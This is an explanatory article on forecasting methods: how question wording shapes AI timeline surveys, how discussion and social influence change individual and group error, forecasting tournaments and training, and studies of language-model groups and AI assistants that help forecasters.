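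The 2018 poll in which the median American gave a 54% chance of human-level AI by 2028 used a fixed-year question. The closest comparison is therefore with the researchers who were asked that form of question, whose 50% date was about 2057, rather than with the 2047 date that combines both forms. This makes the gap between the public and researchers ten years wider. Asking Americans for a year would have produced dates even earlier than 2028 if the form affects them as it affects researchers, but it might have produced much later dates if many of them were saying 50% for want of a better answer.

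A pollster could test the effect of wording by giving each form of the question to a random half of one public sample. Asking some people about 10 years from now and others about 30 would also help. If both groups gave a probability of about 50%, the pollster would learn very little about when they expect the technology.

### Asking for amounts at fixed probabilities

Zhu and colleagues compared similar formats for quantities other than dates, asking online respondents to forecast things like the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble. In the probability format, which corresponds to a fixed-year question, respondents divide 100% among fixed ranges, such as 80 to 85 roubles and 85 to 90. In the quantile format, which corresponds to a fixed-probability question, they see fixed percentages and supply the amounts. For 25%, for example, a respondent gives the number of roubles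 that she thinks the rate has a 25% chance of being at or below.

The study ran over seven surveys, five of which included forecasting. It used five sets of six questions, and each person answered two of the sets in both formats, once in the first survey and once in the fifth. The study mainly compared reliability, meaning whether the same people keep scoring well. One measure was Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and near 0 when doing well on one question barely predicts doing well on the rest.

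| Measure of reliability | Probability format | Quantile format |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, range across question sets | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of variation in accuracy that scores from the other surveys explained | 17% | 66% |

The quantile format was much better than the probability format at identifying people who forecast well consistently. Simulations suggest two reasons. The probability format gives good and mediocre forecasters similar scores when the outcome is close to what everyone expected. It can also give a perfect score to a poor forecaster who put all their probability on an unlikely range and got lucky.

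Greater reliability doesn't mean the forecasts were more accurate. The researchers used a different scoring rule for each format, so average scores can't be compared directly across formats. A format can be excellent for finding talented forecasters without improving most people's forecasts.

Some respondents also misunderstood the quantile format. Their five amounts should have risen from the 5% point to the 95% point, but some people entered them in reverse, and others entered amounts that rose and then fell. An answer of 80, 90, 100, 90 and 80 roubles makes no sense, because the rate can't have a 50% chance of being at most 100 and a 95% chance of being at most 80. People who answer like this may be drawing a bell curve, with the largest amount in the middle. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format but say its instructions and layout need improvement.

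Someone answering a timeline question could make the same mistake by giving a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. It is unclear whether the other results carry over to AI timelines, because an exchange rate will certainly have a value on the chosen day, while AI may never reach a given milestone.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

In its question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

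The experts predicted, on average, that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the vote, but when FRI first published the results, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The table shows three imaginary panellists who would all predict a 23% share but have very different views about how likely the rapid scenario is to win the vote.

| What the panellist believes | Predicted average share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" is the most popular choice |
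|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 10% chance that 95% will choose it and a 90% chance that 15% will | 23% | 10% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will | 23% | 23% |

The share equals the probability only for the third panellist, who expects the vote to be unanimous either way. Similarly, an election candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

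Panellists may not have reported averages. A panellist who instead gave the most likely result would answer 15% with the second set of beliefs and 0% with the third.

The original wording also left out that panellists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in its description had come true. After readers raised both points in November 2025, FRI revised its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The forecasts didn't change, but readers can no longer quote them as the chance that AI will write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days by 2030.

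In LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), panellists did give a probability, but the event was again a judgement by the panel. They estimated, in the eighth wave, the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

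The median chance that it happens was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. People can easily leave out that assumption when they quote these dates. Combining the experts' medians gives an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. That is seven or eight years after the experts' median year, though the estimate is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

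A footnote to the same article describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks may be easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Panellists could reasonably give different years depending on which definition they had in mind.

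The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists leaves a similar judgement to one person. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score the answers even if nobody has agreed on a test for AGI. This is the main advantage of intersubjective questions, since technical tests can turn out to be too easy or to measure the wrong thing. But forecasters have to predict what Bostrom will count as AGI and whether he will say so publicly, as well as what AI will be able to do. A large panel's majority vote depends less on one person's habits, but the panel's membership can change, and nobody knows who would be voting in 2050.

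### What a question writer can do

A concrete definition makes a timeline question easier to settle later and gives respondents less room to imagine different things. It doesn't guarantee consistent answers, since the tasks and occupations questions were both carefully defined and still produced dates decades apart. Asking a few people before a survey what they think a definition covers might catch misreadings, such as taking a question about feasibility to be about adoption. None of these surveys compared the accuracy of forecasts made with vague and concrete definitions.

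Question writers can also tell respondents what AI can already do. The researchers who expected a poker milestone in 2027 might have answered differently if they had known that a system reached it in 2019. But a wrong or outdated baseline could mislead all respondents. LEAP's questions include baselines, but their effect on accuracy is unknown.

Randomly assigning respondents to fixed-year or fixed-probability questions shows how much the answer depends on the form. AI Impacts has tested this thoroughly as a consistency check and found the 17-year gap. Publishing both dates next to the combined one would let readers see that gap. Averaging the two is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which form is better, but it doesn't remove an error that both forms share.

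A survey can check each person's answers for consistency. After a respondent names the year by which she thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened, the survey can ask for her probability that it happens by that year, show her any contradiction and let her decide which answer to change. Software can also reject amounts or years that are out of order. These checks catch slips and misunderstandings, but passing them, like passing other tests of coherence, is little evidence that a forecast is accurate.

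The comparison of quantile and probability formats came closest to testing accuracy because its forecasts had known outcomes, but it measured how consistently people scored and did not involve AI. AI Impacts already has much of the data for a direct test on AI timelines. Its 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones in both formats, and AI systems have since reached many of them. Analysts could fit curves to both sets of answers, use them to estimate each group's probability that a milestone would be reached by a given year, and compare the Brier scores. Many of the milestones were reached together as language models improved, so the result would be weaker evidence than 32 independent tests, but it would begin to show which format is more accurate.

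## What discussion does to individual and group error

Discussion can make the members of a group more accurate on average while making their combined estimate less accurate. This follows from the arithmetic of averages, and it helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether people should talk before they estimate. Most experiments used questions with known answers, such as the number of sweets in a jar, so their results may not carry over to forecasts, especially forecasts of AI.

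### How individuals can improve while the group gets worse

The identity that links the Brier score of a mean forecast to the individual scores also holds for estimates of other quantities:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and the group's mean, so it measures how much people disagree. Each person's error is the difference between her guess and the group's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the truth. If we square these errors and average them, the terms that multiply the two parts together cancel, because differences from a mean add up to zero.

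Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The table shows their first guesses and two sets of guesses they might give after talking.

| | Guesses | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60, 90, 150 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| After an uneven discussion | 80, 90, 100 | 90 | 167 | 67 | 100 |
| After everyone moves halfway to the mean | 80, 95, 125 | 100 | 350 | 350 | 0 |

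The first guesses are poor, but their errors cancel, so the mean is exactly right. In the uneven discussion, the person who said 150 lowers their guess by 50, and the person who said 60 raises theirs by only 20. The average squared error falls by about 1,233, a large improvement, but the variance falls by about 1,333, so the mean is now off by 10. A group's mean improves only if the average squared error falls by more than the variance does.

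In the last row, individual error falls by three quarters only because people moved towards one another, and nobody learned anything about the quantity. So if individuals in an experiment become more accurate after a discussion, that may not be because they reasoned well together. Anyone who needs a single number from the group could average the first guesses, so for them a discussion is worth holding only if it produces a more accurate number than that average. The individual improvement is still useful to people who will each act on their own estimate.

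Some of the experiments below used medians or absolute errors. The identity doesn't hold exactly for these, but similar trade-offs can occur.

### What moves a group towards the truth or away from it

People can combine separate pieces of evidence by talking, which averaging their forecasts can't do. Suppose two people think an event has a 50% chance, and each then learns a different, unrelated fact that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%. If they tell each other what they know, both should forecast 80%, because the two facts together quadruple the odds. But if they had both learned the same fact, 67% would be right, and moving to 80% would count the fact twice.

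Psychologists call it polarization when members of a group lean one way before a discussion and lean further the same way after it. This shift is hard to judge because it is reasonable if the members had separate grounds for their views, but a mistake if they had all read the same article.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Suppose three people are forecasting whether a driverless taxi service will open in their city next year. All three know that the operator has raised money, but only one knows that the council has delayed the permit. They are likely to discuss the funding repeatedly, since anyone can mention it and the others will agree. The delay will come up only if the one person who knows about it mentions it, and she may keep quiet when the others sound sure.

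Discussion can expose mistakes, especially when someone can demonstrate the right answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 online groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. When only fully correct answers counted, members' average accuracy rose in 41 groups and fell in 4. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Only 24 groups ended in full agreement, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. (Leaving out silent members raises the number in full agreement to 57.) Forecasters can rarely prove a point to one another the way people solving a logic puzzle can.

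The effect of discussion depends largely on who defers to whom. Suppose three people guess 60, 70 and 110, and the truth is again 100. If the person who said 110 doesn't move and the others move to 90 and 95, the mean improves from 80 to about 98. If instead the person who said 60 doesn't move and the others move to 65 and 80, the mean falls to about 68, and the average squared error of the individual guesses rises from 867 to 1,075.

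If everyone in a group errs in the same direction, hearing the others may make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) describes how a biased crowd's estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value once people learn what the others think, which can look like well-founded agreement.

People may also change their answers only to avoid disapproval. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation on group estimates, Becker (2018) distinguishes this from changing one's mind because other people's answers are evidence. He cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they were anonymous than when they could see each other. In many later experiments, anonymous participants exchanged numbers by computer, which left out much of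 the social pressure of a meeting and also the arguments that might make a meeting useful.

### Seeing other people's numbers

The best-known evidence against letting people influence each other comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders recorded there in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth. They never spoke to each other, but between answers they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

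When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but the group's central estimate improved only slightly, if at all. The identity implies that individual error therefore fell, and Becker reports that Farrell confirmed this in 2011 by reanalysing the data. So the experiment doesn't show that influence made the estimates worse, although the paper's title might suggest that it does.

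Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers left the truth less central among a group's 12 estimates. They scored centrality from 6, when half the estimates were on each side of the truth, to 0, when the truth lay outside all of them, and the score fell by about one. The students also became more confident, with little or no gain in the group's accuracy to justify it. Someone relying on such a group for advice would see a narrow range of confident answers and could easily underestimate how wrong they might be.

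The result also depends on which average we use. The students' first guesses at the number of assaults recorded in 2006 had a mean of 135,051, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The true figure was 9,272. The geometric mean, which extreme answers affect much less, was 6,039. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to using the geometric mean, but they showed students the ordinary mean. Most guesses were too low, so seeing an average that was far too high moved people up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains the slight improvement, which would mean it was accidental.

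Later researchers have varied the experiment. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier research had found that feedback improved accuracy. In their own experiment, also on factual questions, participants could discuss their answers and see how confident others were. Individuals became more accurate, according to Becker, but they received several kinds of information at once, so the design can't show which kinds helped.

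In two other extensions, participants exchanged estimates on simple tasks. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), online players in groups of six judged proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, so nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Like the Zurich experiment, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared showing people every estimate with showing them only an average. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both cases.

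Across these studies, individuals fairly consistently become more accurate when they see other people's estimates. The studies don't settle whether the group's combined estimate also becomes more accurate, which is what someone running a survey would want to know.

### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect of discussion on error depends on how influence is distributed within a group. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar and the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered three times and earned up to $2.50 for an accurate answer.

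The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the decentralised networks, 40 people each saw the average of four others' answers. In the centralised networks, one person was linked to the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. People in the control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table shows how much errors, measured as distances from the truth, changed between the first and third answers.

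| | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulls towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulls away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| Control | No significant change | No significant change |

In the decentralised networks, individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups, so simply reconsidering an answer explains little of the improvement. The spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, yet the group's mean became more accurate. In the centralised networks, the mean almost always moved towards the central person's first guess. The researchers had chosen that person at random, so the result was sometimes very good and sometimes bad, with no reliable gain overall.

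If everyone had moved towards the others to the same degree, the mean in the decentralised networks should have stayed the same. Becker and colleagues think it improved because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more. Part of this is automatic, since someone with an extreme guess has further to move. But the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the distance between each person's guess and the answers that person saw. The groups where this pattern was strongest also tended to improve most. People with good answers therefore seem to have kept them, which gave these people more influence without anyone having to identify them as experts.

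Becker and colleagues argue that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of about 10%, and their simulations with its data support this. If they are right, the Zurich study missed a modest benefit, and the two experiments' results can be reconciled.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree that the network can be considered on its own. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of centralisation depended on people's initial guesses. This makes sense because a dominant member can only harm a group whose average is already right, but may improve one whose average is badly wrong.

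Becker extended the network design to forecasts by asking 1,286 people with at least a year's investing experience to predict the prices of 55 shares and similar investments about four weeks ahead. For each investment, 40 people saw four others' forecasts and 40 worked alone. He concludes from this and the earlier experiment that, under the right conditions, social influence can make both individuals and the group more accurate. Share prices are a demanding test because the current price already reflects much of what investors know. But that price also gives every forecaster the same obvious starting point, which many AI questions lack.

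### Small groups within a large crowd

None of the network experiments let people explain their answers. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues did, in a 2018 study with a live audience of 5,180 people. The audience answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone, then in groups of five that tried to agree on an answer, and then alone again. The average of the groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. Even the average of just four groups' answers, representing 20 people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

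Holding discussions in separate groups keeps some of the independence that a single large discussion would destroy. Members of a group can correct each other but can't pass their mistakes to other groups, so the errors of different groups can still cancel out. According to Becker, participants' survey responses after the discussions suggested that giving explicit arguments had been an important part of the process. He also notes that Navajas and colleagues did not compare talking with exchanging written numbers, so the experiment can't show how much the arguments added.

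The closest thing to a repeat is a 2026 experiment by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and others, including Navajas. Participants answered similar factual questions, such as how many countries there are in the Southern Hemisphere, and then sought a consensus in small groups by typing short messages in a chat room rather than talking face to face. Averaging the groups' answers was again more accurate than averaging those of independent individuals. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) also lists studies by Pescetelli and colleagues (2021) and Espina Mairal and colleagues (2024) as replications in other contexts. These add useful support, because the 2026 experiment involved one of the original researchers and so is not a fully independent check.

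In the extension most relevant to AI, the 2022 paper *Democratic forecast*, Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues tested predictions of real future events instead of answers about known facts. They found that small groups predicted the future better than either individuals or crowds did. This change matters because one member of a quiz group may already know the answer and tell the others, whereas nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question. A forecasting group can therefore gain only by combining evidence, catching mistakes or weighing its members' views well.

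No one seems to have replicated the forecasting experiment exactly yet. Forecasting tournaments provide more evidence, but their teams often work together for months and may have training or a set procedure, so their results reflect more than the effect of a single conversation.

### When the confident members are right

Discussion helped less consistently in the laboratory studies that Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock published in 2021. They analysed 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams estimated quantities such as geographic distances, historical dates and stock prices. Discussion sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it, compared with averaging the team's first answers, though participants nearly always expected it to help.

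Discussion was more likely to help a team if its more accurate members had also been the more confident ones before they talked. The researchers attribute this to teams listening to their most confident members, which helps when those members know the most. The researchers could not assign knowledge and confidence at random, so this is a correlation across teams, but it fits the network experiment, where people with better answers changed them less.

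Later work has tested related ideas rather than repeating the study exactly, and some earlier findings suggest the pattern has limits. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* (2021) cites evidence that seeing how confident other people are can lead forecasters to change their predictions for the worse. Becker notes that on questions with two possible answers, confident people tend to be more accurate only when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, discussion may strengthen the mistake because confident people can lead the group towards it.

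### Tests with language models

Researchers have recently run similar deliberation procedures with groups of AI language models, but these studies are not replications of any result about people.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When the three models came from different companies and had the same background information, their error fell by about 4%, measured by log loss, which punishes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve.

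Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three different models discuss 44 questions about the 2026 football World Cup before the matches. On 31 of them, the average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 independent forecasts. However, one of the models was more accurate alone than the deliberating groups were. In a separate test on estimating the number of disks in a jar, discussion between copies of a single model did not improve their estimates.

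Discussion did not help identical models, as we would expect if it works by bringing together different evidence and different errors. But models are poor substitutes for people in such experiments. Shao gave models the initial answers of the people in the logic-puzzle groups and let the models discuss them. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the model groups, depending on the setting.

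### Which AI questions meet the conditions

Together, the human experiments suggest that discussion helps most when people bring different information, when those who know more hold firmer views, and when no one person dominates without good reason. Collecting answers before anyone talks and keeping several groups separate also help. Organisers can do both of these on any subject, but the other conditions depend on the question and the participants.

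Discussion seems likely to reduce error on AI questions with a short horizon and a detailed definition, because forecasters often go wrong on these for reasons that another person could point out. Respondents read LEAP's question about AI in school lessons in opposite ways, and a few minutes of conversation about the wording would probably have revealed this. On the LiveCodeBench Pro question, somebody might have noticed from the wording that the best score on any set of problems would count, and shown the others.

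Discussion is less likely to correct a general misjudgement about how fast AI is improving. The XPT's superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on benchmarks, and all three groups in LEAP underestimated how quickly METR's measure would rise. When nearly everyone's forecast is too low, sharing estimates will mostly reassure people. A group could still improve if one member had good reasons for a higher forecast and the others listened. This is a reason to mix people with different backgrounds, since members of the public who follow the same news may have little to tell each other.

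Confidence is also unlikely to track knowledge on questions about the distant future of AI. People learn how much to trust their own judgement of distances or prices because they often find out the answer. Nobody has had such feedback about human-level AI or human extinction, yet many respondents in the 2018 extinction survey were sure of their answers. A discussion that gives more weight to confident people could therefore make the group's estimate worse.

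The mean and median of a group's extinction risk estimates can be far apart, as they were for the guesses about Swiss crime. A group shown its mean may therefore end up with quite different estimates than if it had been shown its median, and the effect of the organiser's choice could be mistaken for an effect of deliberation. Researchers could check whether seeing the number made the Swiss crime guesses more accurate, but for extinction risk they can check only whether the estimates moved closer together.

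## Training, teams and structured procedures in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a research group led from the University of Pennsylvania, tested training and teamwork on real forecasts for four years. Most laboratory experiments on group estimates had lasted minutes and used questions with known answers. The project competed in the IARPA tournament from 2011 to 2015, where most of today's superforecasters earned the title. The questions were about politics and economics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training, so differences between the groups are good evidence of what makes non-specialists more accurate.

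### Random assignment in the first two years

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. They were not typical members of the public, but few can have been specialists in the subjects of most questions.

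In the first year, the researchers divided 1,593 people among nine conditions, which combined three ways of working with two kinds of training or none. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that shared news and argued on a website. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources and guard against overconfidence. The other training taught people to imagine different futures and keep their probabilities consistent.

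Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could update their forecasts throughout. The table shows scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. The researchers used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. It runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, rather than the 0.25 it would score if only one outcome were counted.

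| | Year 1, first week | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Alone but seeing others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Alone but seeing others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
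| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | – | – | 0.25 | 0.07 |

In the first year, people who saw others' forecasts were more accurate than those who worked entirely alone, and team members were more accurate still. This suggests that exchanging reasons improves accuracy more than exchanging numbers alone, a possibility the network experiments could not test. But team members also had lessons in giving constructive criticism and saw their team's score on a leaderboard, so exchanging reasons may not explain all of their advantage.

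In year 1, untrained team members were only 0.02 better than untrained individuals in the first week of a question, but 0.09 better in the last week. In year 2, the gap was already 0.08 in the first week. The year 1 results would make sense if teams helped mainly by passing on news as it came in, but the year 2 result fits that explanation less well.

Mellers and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". They scored individual team members, who can become more accurate just by moving their forecasts closer together. Testing the case for independence would require comparing the average forecast of a team with the average forecast of the same number of people working alone.

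In the second year, the researchers randomly assigned new recruits and people whose first-year condition had ended, but most other returning forecasters kept their first-year condition. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams beat individuals four years in a row. The size of the advantage is less certain. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts it at about 10%, while *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) found ordinary teams only slightly better than individuals in years 2 and 3.

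### What an hour of training achieved

The evidence on training covers all four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. The training changed somewhat from year to year but never took more than an hour. Returning forecasters stayed in the same condition, so only the results for new recruits show whether the effect recurred with newly assigned people.

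| | Improvement in Brier score, everyone | Improvement in Brier score, new recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% (everyone was new) |
| Year 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Year 3 | 6% | 3% |
| Year 4 | 7% | 7% |

The effect of training across all forecasters was statistically significant in each year. Among new recruits, it was not significant at the 5% level in years 2, 3 or 4, but these groups were small (44 to 119 people each). Pooling the three years gives an improvement of about 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.12). Training therefore seems to have a real but small effect.

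Experience alone did not make people significantly more accurate. In year 3, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, though they may have been more diligent to begin with.

In year 4, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts based on a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, were more accurate than the rest. The part of the training on political reasoning had no such association with accuracy. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that only comparison classes matter. The questions on which people used comparison classes may also have been more predictable, because people chose which principle to use and could use a comparison class only where they could find one.

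### Talent and teamwork in the elite teams

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. In year 2 they beat every other group by a wide margin, though they should have fallen back towards the average if their first-year scores had been mostly luck. They also updated their forecasts much more often, making 7.8 per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

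Their success could come from selection, from working together or from both. Horowitz and colleagues separated these by comparing forecasters just above and just below the cut-off for an invitation, which went to roughly the top 2% in each condition. The two groups had almost the same record, so luck largely decided which of them were invited. If selection alone explained the success, the groups should have been about equally accurate the following year.

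An invitation to join improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.20 to 0.33), compared with a gap of 0.15 between trained and untrained individuals in year 2. The invitation estimate includes people who declined, so it probably understates the effect of joining.

The method shows that talent alone doesn't explain the elite teams' performance, but not that their discussions made the difference. Members also got training, more committed teammates and a flattering title, any of which might have made them work harder. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, who were already very good, so an average forecaster might gain more or less from joining an elite team.

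*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which fits this result. A gap between superforecasters and the public therefore partly reflects working conditions the public never had.

### Combining forecasts after people have made them

The project's winning entries depended on how it combined forecasts as well as on who made them. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better records or put in more effort. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, because people often hold different pieces of evidence and an ordinary average doesn't add them together.

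If two people each forecast 67% (odds of 2 to 1) based on different facts, both should forecast 80% (odds of 4 to 1, the square of the original odds) after sharing those facts. If both had relied on the same fact, squaring the odds would make the forecast overconfident. The researchers therefore used questions that had already resolved to estimate how much to adjust the forecasts. According to Mellers and colleagues' 2019 chapter, the algorithm beat the simple average of forecasts in a control condition by as much as 60%.

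### From Delphi to the IDEA protocol

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting, is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Participants answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons from a coordinator, and then answer again. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a version of it to set research priorities. Of 32 experts they invited, 15 answered open questions, and 12 of those later rated the resulting list of questions and methods for importance and feasibility. The study can't show whether the method makes forecasts more accurate, because research priorities have no outcome to score.

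The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method that lets participants talk to each other.

First, each person researches the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best estimate, and how sure they are, as a percentage, that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes before the best estimate is meant to stop people fixing on one number too early. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names and asks for reasons why the answer might be high or low. Somebody may point out that the others have counted trial services, or mention a permit the others had not heard about. The group does not try to agree. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, often with a simple average.

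Ranges need to be at the same confidence level before anyone averages them. Suppose Anna's best estimate is 4 cities and she is 60% sure the number is between 2 and 10, while Ben is 90% sure of his range. A common fix is to stretch Anna's range in proportion, by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5. Her limits are 2 below and 6 above her best estimate, so they become 3 below and 9 above, giving a 90% range of 1 to 13.

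Anca Hanea and colleagues set out the protocol in a 2017 paper and tested it on geopolitical questions from the same IARPA programme, measuring error with Brier scores. Victoria Hemming, Hanea and others tested it on quantities in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants, whose knowledge of the reef varied, into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 outcomes. They measured how close the best estimates were to the truth, how often the ranges contained it and how narrow the ranges were. A group's combined judgement was almost always better than an individual's, and discussion improved both.

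The reef study is encouraging, but its participants were a mixture of specialists and less expert people rather than a sample of the public. All the groups also followed the same procedure, so some of the improvement might have come from having a second try. The study had no comparison group of people who reconsidered alone, which would have tested this.

### Help from a language model

A chatbot can offer some of what a teammate does, such as relevant facts and objections. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with 991 people from Prolific, who could consult an AI assistant while answering six questions about future events. The researchers told one group's assistant to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. They told another group's assistant to be overconfident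 and ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions and did not discuss forecasts.

Both advanced assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, deliberately poor advice helped about as much as good advice, but this similarity depends heavily on one of the six questions. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

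Even a badly instructed model may have supplied useful facts or a more sensible starting number than people would have chosen themselves. Model quality doesn't seem to explain the result, since an earlier study found that forecasts from GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, were not significantly more accurate than always answering 50%. All three groups had some kind of AI assistant, so the experiment can't show how much better people did than they would have without AI.

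Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters most and to make the crowd's combined forecast less accurate by making answers more alike. The data did not consistently support either hypothesis, but with only six questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the crowd's forecast.

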